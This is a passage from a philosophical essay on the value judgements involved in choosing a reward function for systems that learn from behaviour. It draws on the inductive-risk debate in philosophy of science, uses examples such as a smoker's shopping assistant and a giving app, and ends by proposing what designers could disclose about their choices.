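The giving app's threshold has a close parallel in a long dispute about whether scientists make value judgements when they do science. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that they must. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

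In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey replied that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do about it. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, and could be wrong about that too. Magnus (2018), in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*, adds that a wider range is safer to report but less useful. A range of 0 to 1, for example, can't be wrong but gives no information.

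Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Some philosophers still side with Jeffrey, and others hold that values are necessary for deciding how to act, but not for deciding what to believe. Both replies are harder for designers to use than for scientists, because designers' systems act. An app that calculates a 30% chance of concern still has to send the €10 or keep it. When rewards are behaviourally equivalent, their relative probabilities also come entirely from the prior, so a designer can't present them as a finding.

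Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extends the argument to earlier stages of research. Using studies of dioxin, she argues that scientists need values wherever a mistake could have consequences outside science. In one of her examples, as Magnus describes it, scientists had to judge whether prepared slides showed tumours, and environmental regulation depended on their answer. Recording behaviour can raise the same problem. An observer who writes that the commuter "took the wrong train", rather than "took the slower train", has already judged that she made a mistake.

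### Ties, coins and waiting

Another argument is even closer to IRL because it concerns hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. As Stamenkovic describes it in *The Gap and the Error Arguments for Values in Science*, observations confirm a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, which can be value-laden. In IRL, the planner is one such assumption.

Critics reply that when the evidence doesn't settle which of two theories to choose, a scientist doesn't have to rely on values and could flip a coin. Magnus answers that deciding to flip a coin is itself a practical, value-driven choice. For example, someone may flip a coin between two restaurants because she doesn't want to spend long deciding.

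If a system picks a reward function at random, whoever lists the options also sets the odds. Four planner–reward pairs explained the smoker's behaviour. If the system chose among them with equal probability, it would help him stop half the time, supply him with cigarettes a quarter of the time and otherwise do nothing. If it chose with equal probability between a reward of 1 for smoking and a reward of −1, it would supply him half the time.

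Scientists can also wait for more evidence. Magnus grants that this limits the argument, but points out that waiting takes time and that nobody can pursue every hypothesis. A system that already does someone's shopping affects what that person has in the house even if it waits.

Brown, another philosopher of science, objects that both arguments allow values to play a role only where the evidence doesn't settle the question. He agrees that wishful thinking is an egregious error, but he thinks that giving evidence strict priority over values is a mistake, and that we can avoid wishful thinking without it. For selecting rewards, though, giving evidence priority seems a good working rule. Otherwise, a designer who already has opinions about smoking might stop looking for evidence as soon as the software inferred a reward that fit them.

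### Dung's case about alignment research

Hudson (2025), in *Meta-Problems for the Values in Science Thesis*, examines four standard arguments against value-free science: those from gaps, errors, the aims of science, and its concepts. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, uses the arguments from errors and concepts to argue that empirical alignment research is *strongly* value-laden, meaning that values play a larger part in it than in many other sciences.

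Dung's argument from error is that the field is young and uncertain, that its results influence which systems companies release, and that mistakes could do great harm. His argument from concepts uses what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls *mixed claims*, which are empirical claims about something whose definition presupposes a value judgement. "This training method makes the model more harmless" is a mixed claim, because people can disagree about what counts as harm.

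Such disagreements can change the scientific result as well as its interpretation. Suppose a language model's most helpful answers are long and nuanced, but the people whose ratings train it underrate them because long, nuanced answers take effort to read. Dung points out that anyone who understands helpfulness this way may conclude that models trained on ratings are harder to align than researchers had assumed.

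The philosophers Gregor Betz and Uwe Peters argue that researchers can avoid making value judgements by stating their claims conditionally. For example, they could say that *if* harmlessness is whatever these raters say it is, then the method increases it. Dung leaves open whether this could work in principle, but replies that researchers don't do it consistently. None of the empirical studies he cites describes any of its assumptions as ethical in its abstract. He picked this small sample himself, and he acknowledges that only a comprehensive review could show how common the practice is. The sample also reflects how researchers write papers, which they could change.

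Dung sets formal mathematical work aside, and theorems about IRL do better than his examples because they usually begin with a condition such as "if the person is Boltzmann-rational". A paper can cover both the case where a smoker is rational and the case where he is driven by urges, but a product such as a shopping assistant has to either order the cigarettes or not.

### Four objections

The candidates may be equivalent for the task. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that a learned value system needs only to be equivalent to the person's own, not identical to it. If every candidate recommends the same action wherever the system will be used, the second premise fails and the designer can take whichever runs fastest. But she has to predict where it will be used, and that can change. The time and coffee rewards were equivalent only until the railway changed its timetable. She also has to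 define the task. All four explanations of the smoker lead to the same order if the task is "order what he usually buys", but not if it is "help him live well". When she chooses between those tasks, she is deciding what the system is for.

Most rules that look neutral aren't, so using one may not spare the designer from taking sides. The die and the coin gave the smoker different odds, and a uniform prior over rewards favours some policies over others. A rule can still be fair, for example by being public, the same for everyone, and older than the dispute it settles, but these good reasons for adopting it are moral ones.

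Psychology or neuroscience will probably settle some cases that now look value-laden. Suppose brain scans showed that the smoker gets no pleasure from his cigarette, only relief from a craving. Many people would conclude that he would be better off without it. Others could reply that relief is worth having, as it is for someone with a headache. They would agree about the scan but disagree about whether this relief counts as a benefit. Even if they agreed about what the smoker wants, the second gap would remain because, as Gabriel notes, a fully informed person who reasons well about means can still want to harm himself or others.

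The best objection rests on the fact that the stakes are usually small. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can be adequate in narrow contexts such as buying groceries, planning a journey or doing maths homework, where people can readily say how much they would pay for quality or how much time they would give up for comfort. A limited system that learns a poor reward there can do only limited damage. Choosing a reward for the commuter's lunch therefore doesn't require public consultation, and we can accept weaker evidence for it, as in Rudner's example of belt buckles.

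However, a small error in a reward can cause a large loss. Marklund and colleagues note that designers often deliberately reward useful intermediate steps to help systems learn faster. In their three-state example, even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead to the worst possible behaviour. A designer who relies on low stakes should therefore consider what the system could do, not only how close its reward seems to the intended one.

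### Who should choose

The person whose behaviour the system learned from has an obvious claim to choose the reward, especially where the outcome affects nobody else. But Gabriel gives three reasons not to rely entirely on the preferences people's choices reveal: people choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and adapt to what they can get. A woman who could never afford the train may walk to work for years without complaint, and a system that watched her could conclude that she likes walking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preferences change over time, and that a system optimising for today's preferences may influence tomorrow's.

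In practice designers make many of these choices, because they set the limits and the priors. They also know the system best. But Dung worries that profit-oriented companies do most of the leading alignment research. These companies have an incentive to practise what he calls "alignment washing", publishing alignment work to improve their image while avoiding safety measures that would cost them money. He recommends more public funding, and panels of representative citizens who hear from experts and discuss which values are appropriate. The panels would inform researchers but constrain them only modestly, since a liberal society should leave people some room to act on values that others don't share.

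Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. He argues that even a designer who had found the true morality couldn't expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reason, so building it into powerful systems would mean imposing it on people who still disagreed. He instead considers three ways of finding fair principles.

The first is to build on existing agreement, such as that on human rights. Rights not to suffer harm have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. For the smoker, a right to health and a right to run his own life could conflict. Codes of ethics for AI have similar limits. Gabriel cites Anna Jobin and co-authors' 2019 review of 84 documents, which found five recurring principles but wide disagreement about what they meant. Companies had written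 the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

Another way is to use John Rawls's *veil of ignorance* and consider what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. People who didn't know whether they would be contented or reluctant smokers might agree that an assistant should order cigarettes unless its owner had asked it in advance to refuse. This rule would protect both kinds of smoker fairly well, though it wouldn't help a reluctant smoker who never asked. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want safe systems and some human control, but would choose different principles for different kinds of AI.

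The last way is to combine people's views by voting or discussion. Results going back to the economist Kenneth Arrow show that every rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some mild, reasonable condition. Somebody also has to decide who votes. Even so, Gabriel thinks that democratic endorsement can make principles legitimate in a way that a good argument alone can't. He warns against tying systems too closely to present-day morality, which may contain serious errors.

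Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. They argue that common training methods already work somewhat like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally like it.

This proposal is especially useful for selecting rewards because it can determine what a system should do without identifying the person's true reward. A shopping assistant might order cigarettes for a man while his stop-smoking coach refuses to. Both can be doing their jobs, and neither has to determine whether he is rational or driven by urges.

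One objection is that people have to agree on who counts as a stakeholder. The smoker's doctor, his daughter and a tobacco company all have an interest in how shopping assistants behave, and the richest may have the most influence on the standard. Counting everyone's answers equally can also go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of raters who mostly don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, and suggest giving more weight to the people it harms.

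General-purpose assistants are a harder case because their role is so broad. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good one is uncertain about what its user wants, respects her autonomy in hard choices and refuses to harm others. It also recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. The smoker's autonomy is a reason to order his cigarettes, but his wish to be healthy may be a reason not to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to settle such conflicts, and they leave society to decide what the ideal should be.

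These proposals can work together. A fair public process could set the standard for shopping assistants, the standard could let owners decide matters that affect only themselves, and designers could choose the units and the software. But if the standard did not cover cigarettes, the designer would still be deciding for the smoker, who would have a better chance of objecting if he knew this.

### What to disclose

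Rudner thought scientists could become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make. Dung asks alignment researchers to state their most important and disputable assumptions and to examine how far their results depend on those assumptions. He draws on the philosopher Rune Nyrup, who understands transparency as getting the relevant information to the right people in a form they can understand and use.

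The relevant information about a selected reward is which candidates remained, which rule was used to choose among them, and which actions depend on the choice. Disclosures for two of the systems discussed here might look like this.

| | Giving app | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates left | He gives for the woman's sake, for his reputation, or to shame a colleague | He wants his cigarettes, or he craves them without wanting them |
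| Rule | Give if the first is more than 40% likely, counting only his own gains and losses; a survey of similar people suggests 30% | Treat what he usually buys as what he wants |
| Actions that depend on the choice | Making gifts that nobody sees | Reordering cigarettes after he has said he wants to stop |

No designer can list every candidate, because there are infinitely many. She can take a varied handful, work out what the system would do under each one in the situations it is likely to meet, and report where the actions differ. This can miss candidates nobody thought of. Dung also concedes that stating every assumption would produce a web too complicated to use, so deciding which ones to mention takes judgement too. Disclosing a bad assumption doesn't make it any better, but it does give other people a chance to reject it.

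Different readers need different parts of the table. A regulator or an independent researcher would want the rule and the threshold, to test what happens when they change. The man at the station would only need to know that the app makes no anonymous gifts unless he asks for them, not that his bank has considered whether he is spiteful.
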